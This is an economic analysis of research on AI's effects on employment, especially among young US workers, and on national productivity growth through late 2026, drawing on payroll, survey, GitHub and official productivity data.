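Any such comparison needs a measure of how much AI affects each job. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory proposed one, called observed exposure, in Anthropic's March 2026 study of AI's labor market impacts. They count a task only if a language model, alone or with extra software, could at least double the speed of the work, and if people already use Claude for it at work often enough. The task counts in full if Claude performs it outright and half if Claude helps a person do it. An occupation's observed exposure is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

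Here is the calculation for a bookkeeper with a 40-hour week, using invented figures:

| Task | Hours | Use of Claude | Weight | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices | 12 | Automation | 1 | 12 |
| Preparing monthly accounts | 8 | Augmentation | 0.5 | 4 |
| Chasing late payments | 6 | Possible, but rare | 0 | 0 |
| Meeting clients | 14 | Not possible | 0 | 0 |

Observed exposure is 16 out of 40 hours, or 40 percent. It would rise to 55 percent if firms began to leave payment reminders to Claude. A measure of what AI could do in theory would already be 65 percent, because it would count the first three tasks in full.

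What a language model could do can differ greatly from what people use Claude for. Earlier researchers rated authorizing drug refills as a task a language model could fully speed up, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Data entry clerks have an observed exposure of 67 percent, among the highest of any occupation. About 30 percent of American workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, have none.

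Massenkoff and McCrory checked the measure against the US government's employment projections up to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of extra exposure, while the theoretical measure alone showed no such relationship. This supports the measure only modestly, since they note that past government projections were hardly better than extending existing trends. The measure also depends on Claude usage data, so an occupation can look more exposed just because Claude is popular there.

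### Unemployment and hiring in exposed occupations

They then used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who had no exposure. Since the release of ChatGPT, unemployment had risen very slightly more among the most exposed workers, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

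This method could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point, so a rise of half a point in unemployment could easily have gone unnoticed. In the recession of 2007 to 2009, US unemployment doubled from 5 to 10 percent. A similar doubling among the most exposed workers, from 3 to 6 percent, should have been visible.

The two groups were also very different to begin with. The exposed workers earned 47 percent more on average and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. A shock unrelated to AI can affect the two groups very unequally, as in 2020, when the unexposed group lost far more jobs because it did more of its work in person.

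The results for young people were less reassuring. Each month, about 2 percent of people aged 22 to 25 started a job in an occupation with no exposure to AI, and this rate held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and the two rates visibly diverged in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, young people were about 14 percent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Massenkoff and McCrory found no such fall among workers over 25.

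Young people who did not get these jobs may have stayed with their employer, taken other work or gone back to school. Surveys also record job changes imperfectly. Massenkoff and McCrory intended to repeat the analysis as new data arrived, but no update seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence of harm comes from payroll records, which cover far more young workers than the household survey does. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payroll for other firms. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how much of their work language models could in theory speed up, and divides them into five groups.

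Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the two exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample.

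The first version of the study, from August 2025, became known for a 13 percent decline, but that figure was calculated differently. On the current measure, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard, last updated on 21 October, shows the declines have deepened.

Employers hired fewer young people but did not let more of them go. Since 2022, the share of young workers who leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in occupations exposed to AI as in other occupations. Base pay changed little, though the data leave out bonuses and company shares.

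Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate automation from augmentation in each occupation. Young people's employment was weaker in occupations where automation was more common, but not in those where augmentation was more common. Among workers over 40, more augmentation was associated with slightly higher employment. This pattern is probably the best evidence that AI has had some effect on employment, because it is hard to see why higher interest rates or remote work would produce it.

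They tested several other explanations. The result hardly changed when they accounted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, or left out computer occupations, where overhiring in the pandemic was a particular concern. Education made a much bigger difference. Employment of young workers grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved that gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced the gap to 8 points, and it was no longer statistically significant.

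It isn't clear which of these figures is better. Pandemic school closures may have left recent graduates less prepared, in which case the adjustment correctly removes an effect that AI didn't cause. But AI is also good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach from textbooks, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect too.

The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Young people's employment in them, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, and that reversal was complete by November 2022. Earlier overhiring can't easily explain the other 17 points. However, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 under the fullest set of adjustments, and it attributes the earlier part of the decline mostly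 to causes other than AI.

A more serious doubt is whether the figures apply to the whole country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The gap in the survey could have been zero. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differed most for education, health and public administration, partly because the government had changed how it weights the survey. The ADP sample also overrepresents larger firms and leaves out new ones, so it would miss young people who went to work for startups.

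In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the latest version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates within individual firms have become more sensitive to technical choices. They describe the findings as patterns and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

### Workers and firms that use AI in Denmark

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, or what some people use it for, but not whether a given worker or employer uses it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, an updated version of a well-known 2025 paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces about AI use in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI could affect heavily, including accounting, software development and customer support. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official monthly records of each person's pay and hours.

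Workers who used chatbots earned more than similar colleagues who did not, by about 9 percent if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4 percent otherwise, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT was released. In the two years after its release, the pay and hours of the two groups changed almost identically, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. The result was the same for workers who used chatbots every day or said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

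In Denmark, employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI had declined much as it had in the United States, but it had not declined more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Those workplaces hired and lost staff, including early-career staff, at the same rates as others, even where they had bought their own chatbots and trained staff to use them.

Work had changed in other ways. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI initiatives had entirely new tasks because of the technology, such as checking its output, versus 8 percent at other workplaces. Users were also somewhat more likely to have moved to a new occupation, often a better-paid one, but too few had moved to affect average pay.

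### Why the studies disagree

| | Anthropic | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | United States | Denmark |
| Data | Monthly household survey | Payroll records | Worker survey linked to official records |
| Time after ChatGPT's release | About three years | Three years and seven months | Two years |
| Comparison | Workers in the most exposed occupations and in unexposed ones | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | Users and non-users of AI in the same occupation |
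| Main result | No clear rise in unemployment, but about 14 percent less hiring of young people | Young people's employment 19 percent behind | No average effect on pay or hours above 2 percent |

The two American studies mostly agree. If employers stop hiring beginners but keep their existing staff, young people's employment can fall in exposed occupations without much unemployment among people who used to work in them. The household survey also records unemployed people's previous occupation. A graduate looking for a first job has none, so they count towards national unemployment but not towards unemployment in an occupation such as bookkeeping.

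The Danish result is harder to reconcile with an effect of AI. If AI were causing firms to hire fewer beginners, one would expect the biggest reductions at the firms that use it. Finding the same decline at other firms suggests a common cause such as weak demand. However, an employer might put off hiring because it expects to use AI soon, or a firm without AI might lose clients to a competitor that has it. A comparison of users with non-users would miss both effects. Humlum and Vestergaard concluded from several further tests that such indirect effects were probably small.

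The firms that adopted AI first may also have been growing faster anyway, which could hide a reduction in hiring. The Danish researchers checked for different trends before ChatGPT, but that can't rule this out entirely.

Timing explains some of the difference, because the Danish records end in December 2024, when most people used AI through a chat window and few firms had agents that could do a day's work. But much of the American gap had already opened by then, so timing can't explain the whole difference. Rules against firing workers are not an obvious explanation for the rest, because Denmark's labor market is about as flexible as the American one.

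### Other research up to the end of 2026

Some of the newer evidence supports the payroll findings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by L. C. Tucker of the US Census Bureau, who found a similar pattern by age and industry in government records and found that interest rates played only a small role. They also cite California researchers who found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, so the effect may not be limited to hiring.

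Others blame the economy more generally. In a 2026 analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, William Rodgers and Alice Kassens argue that young people are suffering from a job market in which employers neither hire nor fire much. Slow hiring could look like an effect of AI because jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of the people entering them are 22 or older. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21. Using data from online professional profiles, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent AI effect, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this with payroll data.

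An October 2025 study of the whole workforce by the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely changed since ChatGPT's release, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* It also found that unemployed people were not increasingly likely to come from exposed jobs. Brookings' research review, *Research on AI and the labor market*, called the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems a little too cautious about young workers, since several sources point to harm in their case, but the caution about whether AI is the cause seems fair.

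Goldman Sachs economists found that AI has had small effects on employment overall, with a few large exceptions. Financial Express' *300mn jobs exposed* reports that 10 percent more exposure to AI was associated with only 0.1 percentage points less job growth a year in the United States, Canada and France. The difference was at least twice as large among American entry-level workers, and employment in American call centers was 39 percent below its earlier trend. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the bank estimates AI replaces about 25,000 jobs a month and adds 9,000 by making workers more productive. The net loss of 16,000 jobs a month adds up to roughly 0.1 percent of the American labor force a year.

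People who lose a job exposed to AI may now have a harder time finding another. Goldman Sachs found that those who lost one from 2025 onward searched about a month longer than other laid-off workers, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after AI-related layoffs*. The delay was longer for people aged 35 and over. The survey didn't ask whether AI was the reason for a layoff, so the bank inferred it from each person's occupation and industry. Still, the result suggests that a layoff can hurt the few experienced workers who go through one, even while employment among experienced workers as a group holds steady.

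### American employment in November 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and the government lowered its job figures for September and October by 78,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) explains that fewer people are competing for work because there are fewer immigrants and more retirements, so the country may need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

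AI is not an obvious cause of the November decline. Hotels, restaurants and bars lost more than 26,000 jobs, and transportation and warehousing lost nearly 13,000. Most of that work involves physical tasks that language models can't do. Monthly figures are also volatile, and employers had added an average of 70,000 jobs a month over the year.

The low unemployment rate is less reassuring because, in the household survey, unemployment fell as a result of fewer people being in the labor force. According to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026), the labor force shrank by about 1.04 million people in a year, while the number of unemployed fell by about 0.9 million, from 7.8 to 6.9 million. Slightly fewer people therefore had jobs than a year earlier. The separate survey of employers, however, shows that they added roughly 800,000 jobs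 in the year before November.

If AI had pushed many people out of work without raising unemployment, there should be other signs, such as more people who want a job but have given up looking. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026) reports that the number who had stopped looking because they thought there were no jobs for them fell by 120,000 in November, to 328,000. Employers might also cut hours before they cut staff, but the number of people working part-time because they couldn't get full-time work fell by 384,000, and the average working week stayed at 34.4 hours.

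These measures can also miss graduates who fail to find work in their field. A graduate who enrolls in another degree because no accounting firm is hiring may not say they want a job now, and one who works full-time in a shop instead counts as fully employed. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026 and describes their job market as the hardest in years, partly because employers avoid hiring for roles that AI can mostly automate.

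### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced layoffs that American companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a labor force of 170 million. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) notes that companies may not have carried out all of them.

The companies also choose which reason to give. One that hired too many people or is losing customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Others may avoid mentioning AI because they fear public anger. The total also leaves out vacancies that companies decided not to fill, which is where the payroll studies find most of the change.

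A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas shows how unstable these attributions are. Companies blamed AI for 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's ability to do people's work can't have fallen and recovered that much in six months. A few large announcements, or a change in the reasons companies prefer to give for job cuts, could produce such swings.

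A survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, gives a less alarming picture than company announcements do. It covered more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). In the past year, 11 percent of employers using AI had reduced their staff, compared with 12 percent of those not using it, while 39 percent of the AI users had expanded. Of the AI users that cut jobs, 9 percent said AI was an important reason, which is about 1 percent of all the employers using AI. As in the payroll data, beginners were affected more often. The comparison between AI users and non-users has the same weakness as the Danish one, because growing firms may be quicker to adopt AI.

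AI investment has also created jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work related to data centers employs 319,000 more people than the industry's earlier trend would imply. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this number would not give AI's net effect on employment. The layoff figure counts announced layoffs and leaves out reduced hiring, while the construction estimate counts jobs, starts in 2022 and depends on the choice of trend.

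Data center construction jobs make AI's effect on office work harder to see in national employment totals. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that spending on data center construction nearly doubled in a year, to an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October. If that spending slowed, employment could weaken even if the amount of office work done by AI stayed the same.

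### How large a loss the figures could miss

When employers shrink their staff by not replacing people who leave, as in the Institute's model, most of those who left have other jobs or have retired. The beginners these employers would have hired look for work elsewhere, and the lost openings raise national unemployment only while those beginners are searching.

The payroll data can be used to estimate how much of this could be happening. People aged 22 to 25 held about 7.4 percent of the jobs in the ADP sample in 2022, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations, so young workers in those occupations held about 4 percent of all jobs. If their employment had grown at the other groups' rate, it would now be higher by 21 percent of its 2022 level. That difference is about 0.9 percent of all the jobs in the sample.

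So even if AI caused the whole gap and none of those young people found other work, it would have raised the unemployment rate by less than 1 percentage point. The true effect is presumably smaller, because many of them did find other work and the sample has a higher share of exposed jobs than the country as a whole. Beginners could therefore face a serious problem even with national unemployment at 4 percent.

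The evidence is not consistent with recession-scale job losses among office workers. Such losses would have visibly raised unemployment in exposed occupations, and employment in the most exposed fifth probably would not have grown by 4 percent, as it did. The evidence can't rule out a national loss of a few tenths of a percent, or establish how much of the employment shortfall among young workers is due to AI.

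This evidence is also a weak guide to the next few years, since most of these studies end before firms had much experience with the agents of 2026. Even Acemoglu, who expects modest effects, now allows for net job losses of up to 2 to 4 percent over five years. A 2 percent loss over that period would mean jobs disappearing nearly four times as fast as Goldman Sachs estimates they are now.

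## Whether faster tasks raise national productivity

Anthropic's engineers committed about five times as much code per person in May 2026 as in December 2025. Output per hour in American business rose by only 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Both figures can be right because faster tasks raise national productivity only through several steps, and some of the gain can be lost at each one.

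### What happens to the time saved

Suppose a bookkeeper needs an hour to match a client's invoices to bank transactions, but only 12 minutes with Claude. Three clients would then take 36 minutes instead of three hours. If Claude gets one of the three wrong and the bookkeeper has to redo it by hand, the total rises to 96 minutes. If the bookkeeper also spends ten minutes checking each result, it rises to 126. The bookkeeper is then about 1.4 times as fast as without Claude, while an estimate based only on the chats would be five times.

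Employees can spend more time checking work and coordinating as agents produce more. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the median Anthropic employee was spending 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier. Wilmers and colleagues found that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasize autonomy and judgment over technical expertise, which makes sense if employees now spend much of their time deciding whether an agent's work is good enough.

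The rest of the job also limits the gain. If invoices take up 12 hours of a 40-hour week, the bookkeeper in this example saves 3.6 hours and can do at most 10 percent more work. Even that extra work may be delayed if a client sends the bank statements late or a senior accountant has to sign the accounts.

Output per hour then rises only if the firm serves more clients or pays for fewer hours. It doesn't rise if employees walk their dogs on paid time, as a manager in Anthropic's November interviews complained, or write reports that nobody reads. GDP counts final products, so extra paperwork inside a firm adds nothing to it unless customers get more or better products.

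GDP also leaves out some real gains. If a family prepares its tax return with Claude instead of paying an accountant, the return still gets done, but GDP falls by the accountant's fee until the accountant finds other work. The headline productivity figure excludes government, so it doesn't change when a public school teacher plans lessons in half the time.

### Anthropic's estimate and two corrections

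In November 2025, Anthropic estimated what the time savings in Claude conversations could add up to. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would take a person with and without AI. Its estimates included time savings of 90 percent for healthcare assistance and 56 percent for hardware problems.

Anthropic combined these savings using Hulten's theorem, the rule behind Acemoglu's estimate. It multiplies the logarithm of each task's speedup by that task's share of all wages, then adds the results. If AI made tasks worth 11 percent of all wages five times as fast, labor productivity would rise by about 18 percent (0.11 × ln 5), including the effect of the investment that follows. Spread over ten years, that is 1.8 percentage points a year, which matches Anthropic's result. An increase of that size would have doubled the growth rate since 2019, as measured at the time.

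The estimate assumes that AI use becomes widespread within the decade but that the models never improve. It also leaves out the time people spend on a task after they leave the chat, and Anthropic said it might overstate the savings for that reason.

For the January 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Appel and colleagues repeated the calculation with a million conversations and a million API records. Both samples again gave 1.8 points. They then corrected for failures by multiplying each task's logarithmic time saving by Claude's success rate, which lowered the estimate to 1.2 points for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API.

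This correction may be too small, because it treats a failed attempt as saving no time, when failure often adds time. If AI succeeds two times in three, the corrected estimate is that the bookkeeper matches invoices 2.9 times as fast. Adding up the minutes gives only 1.9 times, even before including any time for checking. Appel and colleagues justify their method by assuming that people use AI only for the parts of a task that it does well. That seems reasonable for experienced users, but less so for beginners.

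They also correct for bottlenecks, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up. For example, a teacher who prepares lessons faster still spends as long in the classroom. The size of this correction depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between tasks within an occupation. The table shows the estimates for three values of σ, along with the result for a bookkeeper who spends half the week on a task that becomes five times as fast.

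| σ | Bookkeeper's output per hour | Added US growth if every attempt succeeds | Added US growth after failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 times | 0.7 to 0.9 points a year | 0.6 to 0.8 points |
| 1 | 2.24 times | 1.8 points | 1.0 to 1.2 points |
| 1.5 | 2.49 times | 2.2 to 2.6 points | |

The formula behind the σ = 0.5 estimate is equivalent to adding up the hours. The bookkeeper used to spend 20 hours on the task and 20 on everything else. The task now takes 4 hours, so the same week's work takes 24 hours instead of 40, which makes the bookkeeper 1.67 times as productive. The estimates for σ = 1 and σ = 1.5 assume that the firm shifts its mix of work toward the tasks AI has made faster. If clients want the same mix of work as before, 0.6 to 0.8 points is the most believable of these figures.

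### How often Claude succeeded

In the API data, Claude succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45 percent of those that would take more than five hours. Its success rate fell to 50 percent for tasks of 3.5 hours. On METR's software benchmark, the success rate fell to 50 percent at 2 hours for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and at about 5 hours for Opus 4.5.

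Success in chat conversations fell much more slowly as tasks got longer, probably because users break long tasks into steps and correct Claude along the way. If the trend continued, success would fall to 50 percent for tasks of about 19 hours. Claude succeeded on 66 percent of college-level tasks and 70 percent of tasks that require less than a high school education. The college-level tasks still produced the larger gain because their speedups were larger.

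Claude itself judged whether it had succeeded, using only the transcript, and people tend to bring it tasks they expect it to succeed at. Both could make these success rates higher than Claude would achieve across all the work in the economy. The rates also don't measure the limits of current AI, because the conversations date from November 2025, just before Anthropic released Opus 4.5. In a later study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude was handling more complex and more valuable tasks.

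More reliable models would raise the estimate, but bottlenecks could limit the gain. If Claude never failed, the estimate would return from 1.0–1.2 points to 1.8. With bottlenecks at σ = 0.5, it would rise only from 0.6–0.8 to 0.7–0.9, because the slow tasks would be no faster than before.

Using AI for more kinds of work would matter far more. Appel and colleagues counted only tasks that came up at least 200 times in the million conversations. When they included tasks that came up as few as 15 times, the uncorrected estimate rose to about 5 points a year. They call this a mechanical result of counting more tasks. It would be unwise to treat it as a forecast, because it assumes that everyone in an occupation could get the same speedup that a handful of users got. Still, the estimate depends heavily on whether AI spreads to work that few people use it for now.

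The Institute's scenario model of September 2026 is the closest Anthropic has come to a newer estimate. It assumes much smaller speedups than Claude estimated. AI adds 0.4 percentage points to growth in the last year of the modest scenario and 3.4 in the last year of the substantial one, so the January figures fall between the two.

### From more code to finished software

Anthropic assumed a value for σ, but researchers can estimate something similar from the records software developers leave. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share their code. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools from 2022 to 2026.

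The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests the next lines as a developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take a whole task and work on it alone. Adopting autocomplete raised commits by about 40 percent. With interactive agents the total gain was 140 percent, and with autonomous agents 180 percent. The gain shrinks at nearly every step toward a finished product:

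| Output per developer | After adopting all three kinds of AI tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a numbered version of a program that is ready for people to use. Before it can go out, someone has to review the code, combine it with everyone else's and decide that it works. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and this human work, lower than the 0.5 in Anthropic's bottleneck calculation. At 0.25, if writing code were half of the work behind a release, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 26 percent unless people put more effort into the other half.

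Developers may adopt a tool just as a busy period begins, which would make the tool seem more effective than it is. To reduce this bias, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI. As a check, they ran the same test on coding tools without AI. The comparison mostly covers public projects and leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could have benefited more or less. Counting releases may understate the gain, since a release with twenty new features counts the same as one with two.

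The researchers therefore also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store but little on SourceForge, a software download site. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces, and a larger share of them failed to attract even a modest number of users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover the good ones. In either case, the extra apps would have added little to GDP so far.

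Software is the most advanced use of AI, so task speedups in other fields may also overstate the gains in output. The bottleneck in software may not be permanent. If companies came to trust AI to review and release code, much of the human work that limits output today would become unnecessary.

### Agents that trade for people

AI could also raise productivity by reducing transaction costs, which are the time and trouble of finding someone to trade with, agreeing on terms and checking that the other side keeps to them. In its agenda, the Institute asks when AI agents that negotiate for people would make markets more efficient and fairer. Anthropic has tested such agents with its own employees.

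In the first test, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold employees' belongings on the company's messaging system. Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* reports that agents for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, struck 186 deals. One person ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already owned. Participants rated the deals' fairness at 4 on average, the fairest possible score on a scale where 1 and 7 both meant that a deal was unfair to one side, though Futurism treats it as mediocre.

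Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), was more controlled. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a short chat what they liked to read. Their agents then negotiated over the books. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, and the agents put 61 percent of pairs in the same order as their owners did, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about people's tastes, and much less because of how they traded. When the researchers reran the trading dozens of times, the choice of model affected an agent's results more than the agent's instructions did.

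The efficiency gain therefore depends on how much people are willing to tell their agents, and a five-minute chat is not enough. The effect of the model raises a concern about fairness, because someone who can afford a better agent might get better terms at the other side's expense. That would move money between people without adding to output. Agents might save more time in business purchasing, where staff spend whole days comparing suppliers, but the employees' book swap, which itself added nothing to GDP, can't show how much.

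### What the official figures show

The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, as output grew by 3.7 percent and hours by 0.1 percent, according to the latest official estimates, published on 5 November. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* cautions that quarterly productivity figures swing widely, so longer periods are more informative. The table combines The Tribune's figures with those for 2024 and 2025 from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a report on the same release.

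| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity is growing about 0.7 points a year faster than in the previous business cycle. That is within Anthropic's range for AI with bottlenecks, but the timing does not fit an AI explanation. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, only weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Growth was fastest in 2024, when most people who used AI at work used a chat window, and has slowed since firms began to use agents.

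The mid-2026 starting values in the Institute's model imply that AI had raised total factor productivity by roughly 0.25 to 0.4 percent. That is about 0.1 percentage points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, or nearly 0.2 with the investment that follows. The estimate would double if people used AI for twice as much work as the model assumes, but even then AI would explain only part of the acceleration.

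Building an AI data center adds to GDP whether or not AI makes anyone's work faster. In January 2026, ColoradoBiz reported that economists saw AI investment raising output while hiring slowed. Construction takes many hours of labor, so at first it raises output by more than it raises output per hour. Once the center is running, a small staff looks after very expensive equipment, and measured labor productivity rises because there is more capital per worker. This fits McCrory's remark that labor productivity and total factor productivity were giving opposite signals.

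The business cycle could also explain part of the productivity growth. Over the year to the third quarter, output rose by 2.3 percent and hours by only 0.2 percent. Cautious employers often make do with the staff they have while sales hold up. Average output per hour can also rise when restaurants and hotels cut jobs, as they did in November, just because fewer people work in industries where it is low.

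Nobody can yet divide the growth reliably among these causes, and the data keep changing. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours worked in the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. Together with new data for the fourth quarter, this raised productivity growth for the current cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. That change is as large as AI's entire estimated contribution. Comparing industries would provide better evidence. If AI use were the main cause, productivity should be growing fastest in the industries where people use AI most, after allowing for investment.

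Workers have not received all of the gain. Hourly pay rose 1.0 percent over the year after inflation, about half as much as productivity, and labor's share of nonfarm business output fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Labor's share of income in the whole economy is about 60 percent, but the two shares are not comparable because they cover different parts of the economy.

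### Why the gains may come late

Weak effects today don't rule out large ones later, as the history of office computers shows. One explanation economists give for such delays is the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity can dip before it rises.

Suppose an accounting firm has 20 bookkeepers, who serve 10 clients each. To prepare for using AI agents, the firm has four of the bookkeepers spend a year rewriting procedures, testing the software and training the others. The remaining 16 serve 160 clients, so output per bookkeeper, counting all 20, falls from 10 clients to 8. The next year all 20 return to serving clients and handle 13 each. Measured productivity rises by more than 60 percent that year, although the firm is only 30 percent more productive than it was at the start.

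The distortion arises because the new procedures are an investment, much like a new building, but the national accounts record very little of that investment. Measured productivity growth is too low while firms make these investments and too high once the investments start to raise output. The tools that Anthropic's employees build to monitor their agents are this kind of investment.

Erik Brynjolfsson thinks the United States has already reached the rising part of the productivity J-curve. But growth picked up in 2023, before most firms had invested much in generative AI. If he is right, the dip would have to have come from earlier kinds of AI, or have been too small to notice among the other effects on productivity after the pandemic. More firms may still be at the beginning of the curve, in which case the 2026 figures understate what they are achieving.

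People can also use the J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing result, since productivity growth would be low before a boom and also if no boom ever came. The theory would be more convincing if firms that reorganized early pulled ahead of similar firms that bought the same software and changed nothing else.

### Which expectation fits best so far

The productivity figures are hardest to reconcile with mass displacement. If AI had let firms produce the same output with 10 percent fewer hours, output per hour would have risen by 11 percent. Instead, both hours and output grew slowly over the past year. AI could still be replacing people in particular occupations, but not on a scale that shows in the national totals.

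The estimates do not point to unprecedented growth either. Even Anthropic's estimate of 1.0 percentage point a year would only return US productivity growth to its rate in the late 1990s and early 2000s. After ten years, output per hour would be about 10 percent higher than otherwise. That would meaningfully improve living standards, but growth would still be far slower than in an economy that doubles in seven years.

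The gradual view fits the evidence best so far, though the statistics can't confirm any particular version of it. Acemoglu's forecast amounts to about 0.15 points of extra GDP growth a year, and Anthropic's estimate with bottlenecks is four or five times that. Data revisions, investment booms and changes in hiring could hide either effect. An increase of 1.8 points, Anthropic's original estimate, would be much easier to detect if it lasted several years.

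## How fast AI spreads, and whether its spread can be controlled

If AI eventually eliminates 40 percent of bookkeeping jobs, the number of bookkeepers laid off will depend heavily on how quickly the jobs disappear. In the Institute's model, about 7 percent of cognitive workers normally leave their jobs each year. If bookkeepers leave at that rate, employers need layoffs only if jobs disappear faster than that.

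| Time in which 400 jobs disappear | Jobs lost each year | People hired in the first year | Total layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| 6 years | 67 | 3 | 53 |
| 4 years | 100 | 0 | 162 |

Over twenty years, retirement alone could absorb the loss. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of bookkeepers retire each year, or roughly 400 people over the twenty years. Over four years, only about 85 would retire.

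A fast decline would probably cause more layoffs than the table shows, because people hold on to their jobs when new ones are scarce. If only 4 percent left each year, the four-year decline would require 264 layoffs.

### How many firms and workers use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks employers whether they have recently used AI in any part of their business. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18 percent of firms had done so between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, which gives larger firms more weight, the figure was 32 percent. Only about 10 percent of the businesses contacted in this period answered, but that still produced about 117,000 responses.

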